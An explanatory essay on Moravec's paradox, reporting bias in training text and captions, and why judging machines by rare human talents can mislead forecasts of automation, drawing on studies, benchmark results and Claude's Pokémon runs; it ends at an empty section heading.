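# Reporting bias, the human-centred view of intelligence and forecasts of automation

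## What it means for a task to be hard for a machine

The history of computing suggests that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine, although people usually judge by it. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and with pen and paper it takes several minutes. ENIAC, a computer American engineers finished in 1945, did it in about three thousandths of a second, and by the mid-1950s IBM was selling mass-produced machines that took a few hundredths of a second at most. A small child can point to every cat in a photograph and trace around each one with a finger, but software did not match people on this kind of task until the 2010s, according to *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a 2024 essay by Ege Erdil for the research group Epoch AI.

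That date may be too early, because Erdil had in mind boxes around the cats. Tracing each animal's outline, called instance segmentation, is a stricter test. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that beat the winners of the 2015 and 2016 segmentation competitions, but those contests were between programs. In *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a newer program reached 74% of estimated human performance at outlining everything that fitted a short phrase. The phrases covered far more than cats, so software may well have matched people at outlining cats earlier. Either way, the arithmetic came more than sixty years before.

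Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard.

### Moravec's observation and its short versions

In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult-level performance in solving problems" on intelligence tests or playing checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's abilities in perception and mobility. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reproduces the passage. The popular version, which *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes, omits the words "in solving problems" and so slightly inflates the claim. Moravec was comparing programs that solved set problems with the robots of the time. He also had a professional grievance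 in mind. He recalled that in the early 1970s some people who had written successful reasoning programs seemed to suspect that robots performed badly because robotics attracted weaker minds.

Three years later, Moravec (1991) went further in *The Universal Robot*, claiming that reasoning is "much easier than perceiving and acting" in an absolute sense. His university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, provided someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find the pieces on an ordinary board and move them would still have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and the control of movement.

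Retellings tend to omit the middle figure, which shows that reasoning programs had matched people in a few narrow areas. Machines were far ahead only in arithmetic. In a later article in *Communications of the ACM*, Moravec made the same distinction for the 1950s, when computers did the work of thousands of clerks but the first reasoning and game-playing programs only matched individual beginners. He explained the pattern by arguing that evolution has had vastly longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought, though some researchers doubt that the pattern exists.

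Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar view by trying to get a robot to play with children's blocks. In the late 1960s, Minsky and Seymour Papert connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer at MIT. According to *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the project took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks. Others picked out the robot's own hand in the picture, or used touch to check that a block was where the camera showed it to be. Even the rule that a builder should not take blocks from the tower already standing, which no adult would think to mention, needed careful work. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best," and that people should therefore not trust their quick impressions of which activities are simple.

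In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research is that "the hard problems are easy and the easy ...". The statement is consistent only because "hard" means hard for people the first time and hard for engineers the second.

### Four meanings of "hard"

People who argue about what machines will do next switch between four meanings of "hard": the effort a person feels, the time a skilled person needs, the rarity of the skill, and the computation, data or research needed to build a machine that can do the task.

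Most people call a task hard when it feels like an effort. In an example that Gurevich and Blass borrow from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a friend who is asked during a stroll to work out 23 × 78 at once will almost certainly stop walking. The multiplication takes all of the friend's attention, whereas the walking took none. But attention is a poor guide to how much machinery a task requires. According to Minsky, people notice simple processes that work badly more than complicated ones that work perfectly, so a task may feel easy only because the machinery behind it is working well.

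Tasks that take longer often take more mental effort, but tracing cats takes a great deal of patience and almost no thought. *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (Benenson, Popov and Ferrari, 2019) describes outlining objects by hand as very time consuming, and reports doing it three times faster than with ordinary drawing tools by pairing each annotator with a segmentation program. Time is easy to measure, and in 2016 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng used it in a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell objects that far more goes on in that second than Ng's rule allows for. A person can take in a crowded pavement at a glance because most of the processing is unconscious perception, which engineers have struggled to reproduce.

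The rarity of an ability depends on the whole population, so it cannot be inferred from one person's effort or speed. Erdil argues that people judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outstrip the median person, which this field calls performance variance. Mathematical research looks very hard by this measure, since one researcher could easily be ten times as productive as another. Walking looks trivial because almost everyone does it about equally well. Effort and rarity coincide often enough that people treat them as the same thing, but they sometimes differ. The few people with perfect pitch can name a note without trying, while memorising a telephone number takes effort even though nearly everyone can do it.

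Engineers call a task "hard" when building a machine to do it takes a lot of resources, of which computation is one of several. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. ENIAC managed about 500 FLOP/s. Erdil estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and that a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs at a similar level. If that is right, a lack of processing power no longer explains why a machine fails at something a toddler can do.

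Preparing the data to train a model can take a lot of work even when the training itself takes little computation. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, over many examples, until its outputs come close to the desired ones. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their outlining program in one to two days on one machine with eight processors. Carion and colleagues, by contrast, assembled 5.2 million images with 52 million outlined objects, and they needed human annotators to correct the cases that their automatic checkers could not settle.

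Nobody can estimate in advance how much research a task will need, because the research consists of finding a method that works. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. In 1991 he had expected the first general-purpose robots, including some that would clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients, between about 2000 and 2010. The failure of that forecast suggests that progress depended on more than hardware.

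To decide whether a machine can do a task, developers usually rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can make a task look easier than it is. Mitchell points to tests with names like "reading comprehension" on which programs had outscored people by 2021. The people were typically paid crowd workers, the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and many of the tests let a program get the right answer through statistical shortcuts.

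A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2024, Gurevich and Blass described such models as using roughly the same amount of computation on each word, however difficult the question. They knew of no settled way to add slow, deliberate thought. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It can use more FLOP on a harder question, so engineers can count FLOP as a rough counterpart to human effort.

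### Chess, laundry and translation

Three familiar tasks show how far the four meanings diverge. The entries for people are everyday estimates.

| Task | Effort a person feels | Time a skilled person needs | Rarity of the skill | Cost of building a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at master level | High | Hours for a serious game | Very rare | Modest by about 1990 |
| Folding laundry | Low | Minutes for a basket | Nearly universal | High |
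| Professional translation | Moderate | Days for a long document | Uncommon | High for decades, then much lower |

Chess ranks as the hardest task by effort and rarity, but the easiest by the cost of building a machine to do it. Translation ranks hardest by time, but only because the table compares translating a long document with playing a single game. Comparing a paragraph with a tournament would reverse the order. Ranking tasks by human time requires choosing the size of each task first, and that choice can determine the ranking.

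Laundry ranks lowest in all three human columns, so folding a shirt gives a person no hint of how hard it is to build a robot that can do it. Minsky's robot took years of work to handle rigid blocks with straight edges. A shirt crumples, its folds cover its edges, and it changes shape each time a gripper touches it, so a robot has to solve the same problems of seeing and grasping again after every move. Erdil makes the general point with chess, language and muscle control. People naively rank them in that order from hardest to easiest, and he thinks the true order is the exact reverse.

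"Exact opposite" oversimplifies the case of translation, which has become easier for machines over time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, saw the field stagnating in both translation and game playing. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four levels and advised researchers to work on the "simple formal" one. He placed translation outside that level, among problems that require insight and perceptive guesses, and also excluded chess because it was too complex to compute in full. He was proved wrong about chess within a few decades, while translation remained hard for longer. By 2021, Mitchell listed translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. She credits the wider advance behind this to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and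 better training methods. Translating was still as tiring for people as it had been in Dreyfus's day, but machines now had more data and computation.

Part of the disagreement over translation concerns what counts as translating. A 2022 version of the encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* still listed machine translation as a problem that might require general intelligence, on the grounds that a translator must follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce the author's intent. Mitchell was writing about translating sentences. Both tasks are called translation, but a program could do well on hers and fail on the one the entry describes.

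### Why early researchers chose chess and logic

The first generation of AI researchers tested machines on tasks that demand high intelligence in people. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), they wanted to give machines some of the traits that people value most in themselves, so they wrote programs that played checkers and chess, proved geometry theorems and solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes a traditional focus on "high-level" abilities. It was natural to reason that if only clever people play chess well, a machine that plays chess well must have some of what makes them clever.

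Chess and logic also had practical attractions. They have explicit rules, a programmer can write any position or formula as a string of symbols, and a checkmate is indisputable. Conversation has no equally clear measure of success. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner could not tell its conversation from a person's, but a later program called Eliza did surprisingly well at conversation with simple rules and superficial tricks. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), this exposed the weakness of imitation as a test and strengthened the case for games.

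Symbols also let researchers skip perception. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, maintained that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Mitchell finds the same assumption in most of the early work, which dealt with reasoning about input that had already been perceived. Researchers continued to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans even after the field moved beyond symbolic methods. After the program AlphaGo beat leading players of the board game Go, its developers at Google DeepMind described Go as among "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging, and cited the psychologist Gary Marcus's counter-example of charades, a party game that requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

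## Reporting bias: what people leave unsaid

People leave out most of what they expect their listeners to know, such as the rule about the tower that Minsky had to spell out for a robot. This does little harm between people, because the listener fills in what is missing. But it causes trouble for a program that learns only from what people have written.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called the mismatch between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". Researchers in their field, which builds software to extract general knowledge from large collections of text, tended to assume that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. The assumption works up to a point. One program, Knext, extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the reverse 126 times. But it also extracted the claim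 that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times, although nearly everyone has both.

Their best-known example compares murder with breathing. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Taken as rates, these counts would mean that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. "Murdered" is still more frequent when "inhaled" and "exhaled" are added to the count for breathing. Knext, however, extracted more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murder (16,890). It discarded any claim about murder that lacked a victim, so the way a program filters text also affects what it gets wrong.

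Transport allows a cleaner comparison because there are official counts of crashes. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

### How the error arises

In an invented example of reporting bias, a firm has 30 employees who come in every day of the year, which makes 10,950 arrivals. In their messages and diaries, they mention one in a thousand punctual arrivals and one in ten late ones. They mention each traffic accident twice.

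| What happened | Times in the year | Share of arrivals | Mentions per occurrence | Mentions in text | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived on time | 10,000 | 91.3% | 0.001 | 10 | 5% |
| Arrived late | 900 | 8.2% | 0.1 | 90 | 45% |
| Had an accident on the way | 50 | 0.5% | 2 | 100 | 50% |

The number of mentions of an event is the number of times it occurs multiplied by the mentions per occurrence. A program that reads the messages has only the mentions. If it treats them as a record of arrivals, it will rate an accident as ten times as likely as a punctual arrival, when punctual arrivals are 200 times as common. The estimate is off by a factor of 2,000, which is the ratio between the two mention rates. The program cannot correct for those rates because nobody writes them down. More text of the same kind does not help, because ten years of messages would contain ten times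 as many mentions of everything and the shares would stay the same.

Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons why mention rates differ so much. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore write "a blue pencil" more readily than "a yellow pencil", and nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". The second is that people write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire covers the homes and the human deaths but not the chipmunks. Rarity alone is not enough for people to mention something, since a scratch on the left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy but hardly matters to anyone.

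Later researchers mostly define the term by the first reason alone. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), for example, attributes the discrepancy to "obvious events being rarely attested". This narrower definition makes it easier to separate reporting bias from publicity, which depends on what interests people.

Text contains indirect evidence of what its writers take for granted. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. In the invented firm, one message that reads "late for the first time this year" is better evidence of punctuality than any count of the word "late". Gordon and Van Durme recommended looking for sentences like these, but warned that "a plane that crashed" still appears more often than "a plane that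 landed". At worst, they thought, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge a program could learn from text.

### Colours and unlikely events

Colour gave researchers a convenient way to test that limit on language models, because people agree about the usual colour of a banana but seldom mention it. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They wanted a record of colours that did not come from text, so they built CoDa. Crowd workers rated, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours, and the researchers turned the ratings into a distribution for each object. To catch careless workers, they included spinach in every batch and rejected anyone who did not rate it more than half green.

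Of the 521 objects, 198 had a single typical colour, like carrots, and 115 could be almost any colour, like cars. The rest had a few typical colours, like apples. Writers were less likely to name a colour when it was obvious, as we would expect from reporting bias. In the Google books, a colour word came before the names of single-colour objects about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for any-colour objects.

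Paik and colleagues then gave 14 language models of the day sentences such as "Most bananas are…" and compared the probabilities of the 11 colours with the human ratings and with the counts from books. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models' answers correlated at 40 to 43 with the human ratings, depending on the type of object, and at about 63 with the books. The models' answers therefore reflected how people write about colour more closely than what colour things are. The researchers also trained a small extra network to read colours out of each model. With this method, CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, reached 64 against the human ratings, while the best text-only model reached 55. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model's understanding of language.

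For colour, the limit applied mainly to small models. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on the same 521 objects. Choosing the colour that most often preceded the object in books was right 36% of the time, and the best of the earlier models was right 38% of the time. Google's PaLM reached 65% when the prompt included five worked examples. On single-colour objects, where reporting bias should reduce accuracy most, PaLM reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 82%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgement rose from 53 to 66, while its correlation with the books fell from 62 to 60.

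Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM scored only 43% overall. Liu and colleagues could not say how the larger models avoided being misled by word counts. The models might have memorised longer passages that state an object's usual colour, or learned what a word like "most" implies. They seem to have used evidence that a count of neighbouring words misses, just as a count of "late" misses that someone "late for the first time this year" is usually on time.

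Events are a harder test than colours because there is no short list of possible answers. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested which sentence in a pair language models rated as more probable. In some pairs the worse sentence was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In others it was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". The revised version covers five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). They rated the possible sentence above the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, but the likely sentence above the unlikely one in only 74% to 84%. People scored 100% on the first kind of pair and 95% on the second, and guessing would have given 50% on both.

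Reporting bias could explain that pattern. People write a lot about unlikely events and almost nothing about impossible ones, so text separates the possible from the impossible better than it separates the likely from the unlikely. Kauf and colleagues offered this as one explanation but did not test it. Another possible explanation is that the impossible sentences mostly broke a simple rule about the verb, such as the rule that a buyer must be alive.

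*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) casts doubt on how well models recognise impossible events. Every model tested scored at or below chance at telling an impossible sentence from a merely improbable one when the impossible sentence contained a word related to its subject, such as "brake" in a sentence about a car being given a parking ticket by a brake. Nobody writes about brakes issuing tickets, so the models cannot have been relying only on how rarely text reports such an event. The association between cars and brakes probably misled them. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models judging whether one statement follows from another made more mistakes when word frequency was a poor guide to the answer. Some errors that look like reporting bias may therefore come from a more general reliance on which words are common and which go together.

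### What captions leave out

Training on pictures helped with colour, but the text that accompanies pictures also leaves things out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone posting a photograph, who is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to record that 37 people are standing behind a field. The researchers used pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say, to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack: where things are relative to each other, what came before or after, how many things there are, and what is absent. For example, people don't caption a picture of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots".

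Researchers searched for keywords such as "left of" and "before" in the training data of several models, then checked samples by hand to discard false matches like "jeans under $25". In LAION-2B, a collection of captions from the web, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions described position, 0.1% used negation and 0.2% involved time, while 1.7% involved counting. For comparison, the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

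Models trained on LAION were correspondingly weak, while people got everything right. One of the two largest versions of OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to captions, chose the correct description of position 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On negation, where guessing would also give 25%, it scored 13% because it in effect ignored the word "not". On counting, the best represented of the four, it scored 60%, compared with 11% for guessing.

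Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale helped by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size, amount of data and length of training. More computation did not improve performance on position or time, and improved it only slightly on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding foreign captions translated into English to the data lowered three of the four scores, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out much the same things.

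These results do not fully support the paper's title. The 32 models compared all came from one family, and Kamath and colleagues noted that its training method lets a model ignore a phrase like "left of" even when it appears. The main objects in a picture are usually enough to match it to the right caption. The training method may therefore be partly responsible, along with the data. Some commercial systems did far better on the same tests. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 98% on position, 97% on time, 88% on counting and 65% on negation, though OpenAI has not disclosed what data it used. None of the models tested was newer than 2024, so the scores do not describe the systems of late 2026.

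In the more persuasive experiment, Kamath and colleagues changed what people wrote by varying their instructions. They paid participants to caption the same 100 photographs under one of four sets. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information.

| Source of the instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
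| COCO, no request for any of the four | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked for position and counts | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo, asked for position and counts | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, asked for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Negation and time became common only when the instructions asked for them. COCO's instructions told people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. When the researchers required at least 50 words, mentions of position and number roughly doubled, but negation and time did not appear.

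Better data also helped a model slightly. When the researchers further trained LLaVA-1.5 on a mixture in which 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The researchers lacked the resources to train a large model from scratch on captions written to their instructions, so it remains unclear how much of the gap such captions would close.

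### Tacit knowledge and publicity

The participants could describe time and absence as soon as someone asked. Tacit knowledge is knowing how to do something without being able to state the rules for it, so people cannot report it even when asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

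In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers could write instructions for routine clerical tasks, but not for work that depends on judgement, persuasion or adapting to physical surroundings, because the people who do that work cannot explain how they do it. The writer Nicholas Carr had objected that a machine can produce the same result as a person without following the same rules. Machine learning weakens the argument for a different reason, since a program can learn from examples what no expert can put into words. AlphaGo became strong at Go by learning from large numbers of past games. But learning from examples requires a record of them, and for many everyday skills nobody has made one.

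Reporting bias and tacit knowledge often leave gaps in the same texts. Gordon and Van Durme listed things that children learn before they can talk, such as that solid objects persist and that people cannot walk through walls. Any adult can state these facts when asked, so their absence from text is reporting bias. Knowing how tightly to hold a wet glass is tacit, because it is hard to put into words. A page about washing up will probably mention neither. An interviewer could recover the facts by asking, but capturing the grip would take recordings or practice.

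Striking successes also distort the record because they attract publicity. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. They also retold a story about Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense by hand. Cyc's software once inferred that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because everyone in its database from that time was.

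Publicity differs from the narrower kind of reporting bias in that its audience cannot fill in what is left out. Readers of "green banana" already know that bananas are usually yellow, so leaving that unsaid mostly misleads machines. But viewers of a company's video of a robot folding a shirt are misled too, because they cannot tell how many earlier attempts failed and the company has little reason to tell them.

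Reporting bias can mislead people too when they have no relevant experience of their own. Kauf and colleagues cite research which found that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals were consistent with the inadequate information about colour in what sighted people say.

### Two extensions: jobs and AI progress

Most people are in a similar position when they think about jobs they have never done, so the term can also apply beyond text and the programs that learn from it. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil how much it would change his outlook if AI systems could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil said it would change very little. He expected it sooner, and did not think anyone held a job that consisted of booking flights. He argued that people look at an occupation and decide that it consists of one task. They imagine that travel agents "just book hotels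 and flights", but booking takes up only a small part of an agent's time, so automating it would not automate the job.

Erdil gave no figures for how travel agents spend their day, though a time-use survey could supply them. Patel made the more basic objection that everything else people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that this was like describing all of life as moving parts of the body. Each movement may be simple, but putting them together is difficult.

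The travel-agent argument depends on two claims. The first is that the job includes many tasks outsiders never hear about, and the second is that some of those tasks, or the work of combining them, are hard for a machine. Reporting bias supports only the first. If the unmentioned tasks were all as simple as booking a flight, the popular description would be incomplete but not far wrong about how hard the job is to automate.

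The other extension concerns accounts of AI progress, which tend to list feats and leave out what the machines of the time could not do. In the same conversation, Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, summed up the previous decade as victories at Go, chess and the video game Dota, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning, coding and perhaps mathematics. Erdil mentioned that Anthropic's Claude could give a stuck player fairly good advice about a cave in *Pokémon Red*, but got stuck in that cave for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

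Besiroglu used the list to argue for caution. He estimated that a major new ability had arrived roughly every three years, so he thought it worth asking how many were still missing. But a rate calculated from memorable feats depends on which tasks researchers chose to attempt, and which feats people remember and count as major.

The calculation in the example of the invented firm applies to both extensions. How often people hear about part of a job, or about something an AI system did, depends on how often it happens and on how likely anyone is to mention it. Repetition does not correct the error, because a thousand people who have never worked in a travel agency can pass on the same one-line description without adding any of the work it leaves out.

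Descriptions of jobs fit the original idea of reporting bias more closely than lists of AI feats do. Travel agents and accountants both answer emails, so a speaker who wants to distinguish the two jobs follows Grice's maxim and leaves the emails out. A travel agent could supply most of the missing tasks on request, apart from the tacit ones. Lists of AI feats are more like publicity. Readers cannot infer the failures, and asking the developer may not help, because it may not have counted them or may prefer not to publish the count.

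The evidence is also much weaker for jobs and AI progress than for text. Paik and colleagues compared what people wrote about the colours of 521 objects with the colours people judged them to be. Erdil and Besiroglu offered no comparable measurement for either jobs or AI progress.

These errors can also run in different directions. Leaving tasks out of a job's description generally makes the job look easier to automate than it is. A list of AI's feats omits its failures, which makes AI look more capable than it is. But the list also omits dull improvements, such as a system making fewer mistakes on invoices than a year earlier. Someone who relies on such a list could overestimate AI's abilities overall while underestimating its progress at ordinary work.

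## Measuring machines by human talent

Most of the feats on Besiroglu's list, such as winning at Go or solving hard mathematics problems, are things few people do well. In a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, where both then worked, Erdil and Barnett argued that this leads people to overestimate how capable the machines are in general. Matthew Barnett expected faster progress than Erdil did, but they agreed on this point. Their argument has four premises:

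1. A skill impresses people when few people have it.
2. People overlook the skills that nearly everyone has.
3. Most work depends on those overlooked skills.
4. A machine can have an impressive skill without the ordinary skills that go with it in a person.

If these claims are true, an impressive feat is weaker evidence of general competence in a machine than in a person. The argument is against the human-centred view of intelligence, in which people judge a machine's ability by the skills that distinguish clever people and assume that its skills go together as they do in people.

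### Are the premises true?

Barnett's example of an impressive skill was proving theorems, which he thought would seem routine if everyone could do it. The history of reading supports him. In medieval Europe, people who could read were considered learned, but an adult in a rich country today gets no credit for it, although the task is much the same. People also have to value a rare skill to be impressed by it. Few people can wiggle their ears, but this isn't seen as a sign of intelligence.

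People overlook common skills such as speech and balance until someone loses them, for example after a stroke. Erdil described a similar pattern with machines, in which researchers paid little attention to some abilities until AI systems became good enough at everything else for the gap to show. He mentioned the AI researcher Yann LeCun's questions about what happens when someone puts one object on top of another. Models became much better at answering these questions, but this did not lead to the economic transformation that human-level competence would bring, so the models must have lacked something else as well.

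Erdil thought the most important overlooked skill was agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and adapt the plan when circumstances change. Barnett put more weight on keeping track of context, because most American jobs depend on a long history of earlier work. He had tried giving routine chores to Operator, an early OpenAI program that used a computer on a person's behalf. It repeatedly looked at the same content, and could get stuck on a page if the button to continue was not labelled "next".

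Software without agency can still be very valuable if people arrange the work around it. Erdil himself thought that ad-targeting AI probably accounted for most of the revenue of companies such as Facebook and Google. The third premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about replacing workers than about making money.

Erdil based the fourth premise partly on puzzles that Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models, had given them. In one, a model had about $10 and a row of numbered files, one of which contained a password. Opening a file cost $1, and the model was told that if a file was empty, all the lower-numbered files were empty too. The password had to be in the last file, because otherwise that file would be empty and so would every file before it, including the one with the password. Even reasoning models opened files at random until they happened to reach the last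 one.

In the other puzzle, one of ten files held a password worth $3, and opening each file cost $1. Finding the password takes 5.5 attempts on average, so a player who keeps going until they find it loses $2.50 on average. The best choice is not to play, but the models usually played. Both puzzles are short, so limited memory cannot explain the mistakes. Erdil thought that most reasoning in daily life is more like solving these puzzles than like competition mathematics. However, he gave no success rates or comparison with people, and he was describing the models of early 2025.

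### Why exams work for people

Many employers interview programmers with short puzzles like those on the website LeetCode. Programmers often complain that the puzzles have little to do with the job. According to Barnett, employers use them anyway because people who are good at the puzzles also tend to be good at long projects. The interviewer does not need to check whether candidates can follow a vague request or notice that they have opened the wrong file, because nearly all of them can.

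An invented example shows how the same exam can fail for a machine. In it, a piece of work requires solving a technical problem and then carrying the solution through. The chances of success at the two steps are independent, so they can be multiplied.

| | Solves the problem | Carries it through | Finishes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak candidate | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Strong candidate | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
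| Machine | 95% | 20% | 19% |

An exam that measures only problem-solving ranks the two people correctly, because they are equally good at the rest of the job. It also ranks the machine first, although the machine would finish the least work. If the machine's chance of carrying work through rose to 95%, it would finish 90% of its work and overtake both people, but its exam score would stay the same. Such an exam can therefore overstate a machine's usefulness at first and later miss a large improvement.

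In April 2025, Besiroglu gave Patel a real example from programming. He thought OpenAI's o3-mini-high was probably the best model at competitive programming, in which contestants solve short, well-defined problems against the clock, but not the best at helping people write useful code. Erdil preferred Anthropic's Claude for ordinary software work, which, he pointed out, often involves a large body of existing code and vague instructions.

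Neither Erdil nor Barnett offered a measurement, apart from Erdil's remark that businesses were spending more on Claude. They also agreed that the best human competitive programmers are not the best software engineers either, which weakens the case. Two skills can be correlated across the whole range of ability even if the people who are best at one are not the best at the other. Showing that the link is looser in machines would require measuring it in both humans and machines.

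Mitchell extended her criticism of benchmarks in a 2024 essay, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, titled after a headline in *Nature*. She gave four reasons why a high score may mislead. First, the model may have seen the questions in training or, second, questions very like them. Third, it may have found a shortcut, as one program did when it treated a ruler in a photograph as a sign that a skin tumour was malignant. Fourth, even a score free of these problems may not predict real-world performance as it does for people. Better security and fresh questions would help with the first three problems, but not with the fourth.

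### Claude in Mount Moon

Erdil's main example of a model that had the knowledge for a task but could not carry it out was Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. In this game, then nearly 30 years old, the player walks through towns and caves on a map made of squares and fights battles. David Hershey, who led the project at Anthropic, said in Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to see how Claude coped with working over a very long period. After more than a month of runs in early 2025, Claude had not finished the game.

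Claude got stuck in Mount Moon, a cave near the start of the game. It had learned about the cave from the many walkthroughs online, but Erdil told Barnett that it took about 72 hours to get out (he told Patel 48). He said that when a model went through the wrong door and arrived somewhere unexpected, it would often conclude that the game was broken.

A walkthrough is useful only to someone who already has several ordinary skills. To follow an instruction to take a particular ladder, a player has to recognise the ladder on the screen, walk to it, and remember which ladders led nowhere. Most people who can read the instruction can do all of this, so walkthrough writers do not explain it. Claude could repeat the instruction without being able to do these things reliably.

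Claude also had help from its harness, the software that connects a model to a task, in this case by showing it the game and passing back its button presses. The early harness gave Claude information from the game's memory as text and a navigation tool. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, according to qingze in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*.

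Claude finished Pokemon in 2026. *On getting unstuck* describes gradual improvement rather than a single breakthrough. Claude got better at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision until it was just good enough to finish, though it still got stuck a lot. Part of the improvement came from the harness, which let Claude save screenshots to look at later. But a commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* pointed out that the developers had also removed some help, including a second copy of Claude that checked whether the first was stuck. The same commenter said that forecasters had clearly been too optimistic in 2025 about when Claude would finish, but had done well in 2026.

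Other models finished sooner with more help, including Google's Gemini, which completed *Pokémon Blue* in 2025. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that the Claude project was a better test of the model itself because its harness gave the model less help. This difference mattered less by mid-2026, because Anthropic had announced that Claude Fable 5 completed *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, from the screen alone. As qingze noted, the company did not give the number of attempts, the number of steps or the cost, so he set out to repeat the run.

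The episode supports the rarity argument as a description of 2025, but it also shows how quickly the gap could close. Erdil had told Barnett that agency was probably not the next ability AI would master, and that a sudden improvement at Pokémon games, especially unfamiliar ones, would change his mind more than rapid revenue growth would. The improvement came within about a year, although on games with plenty of walkthroughs.

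### Unfamiliar games and everyday computer use

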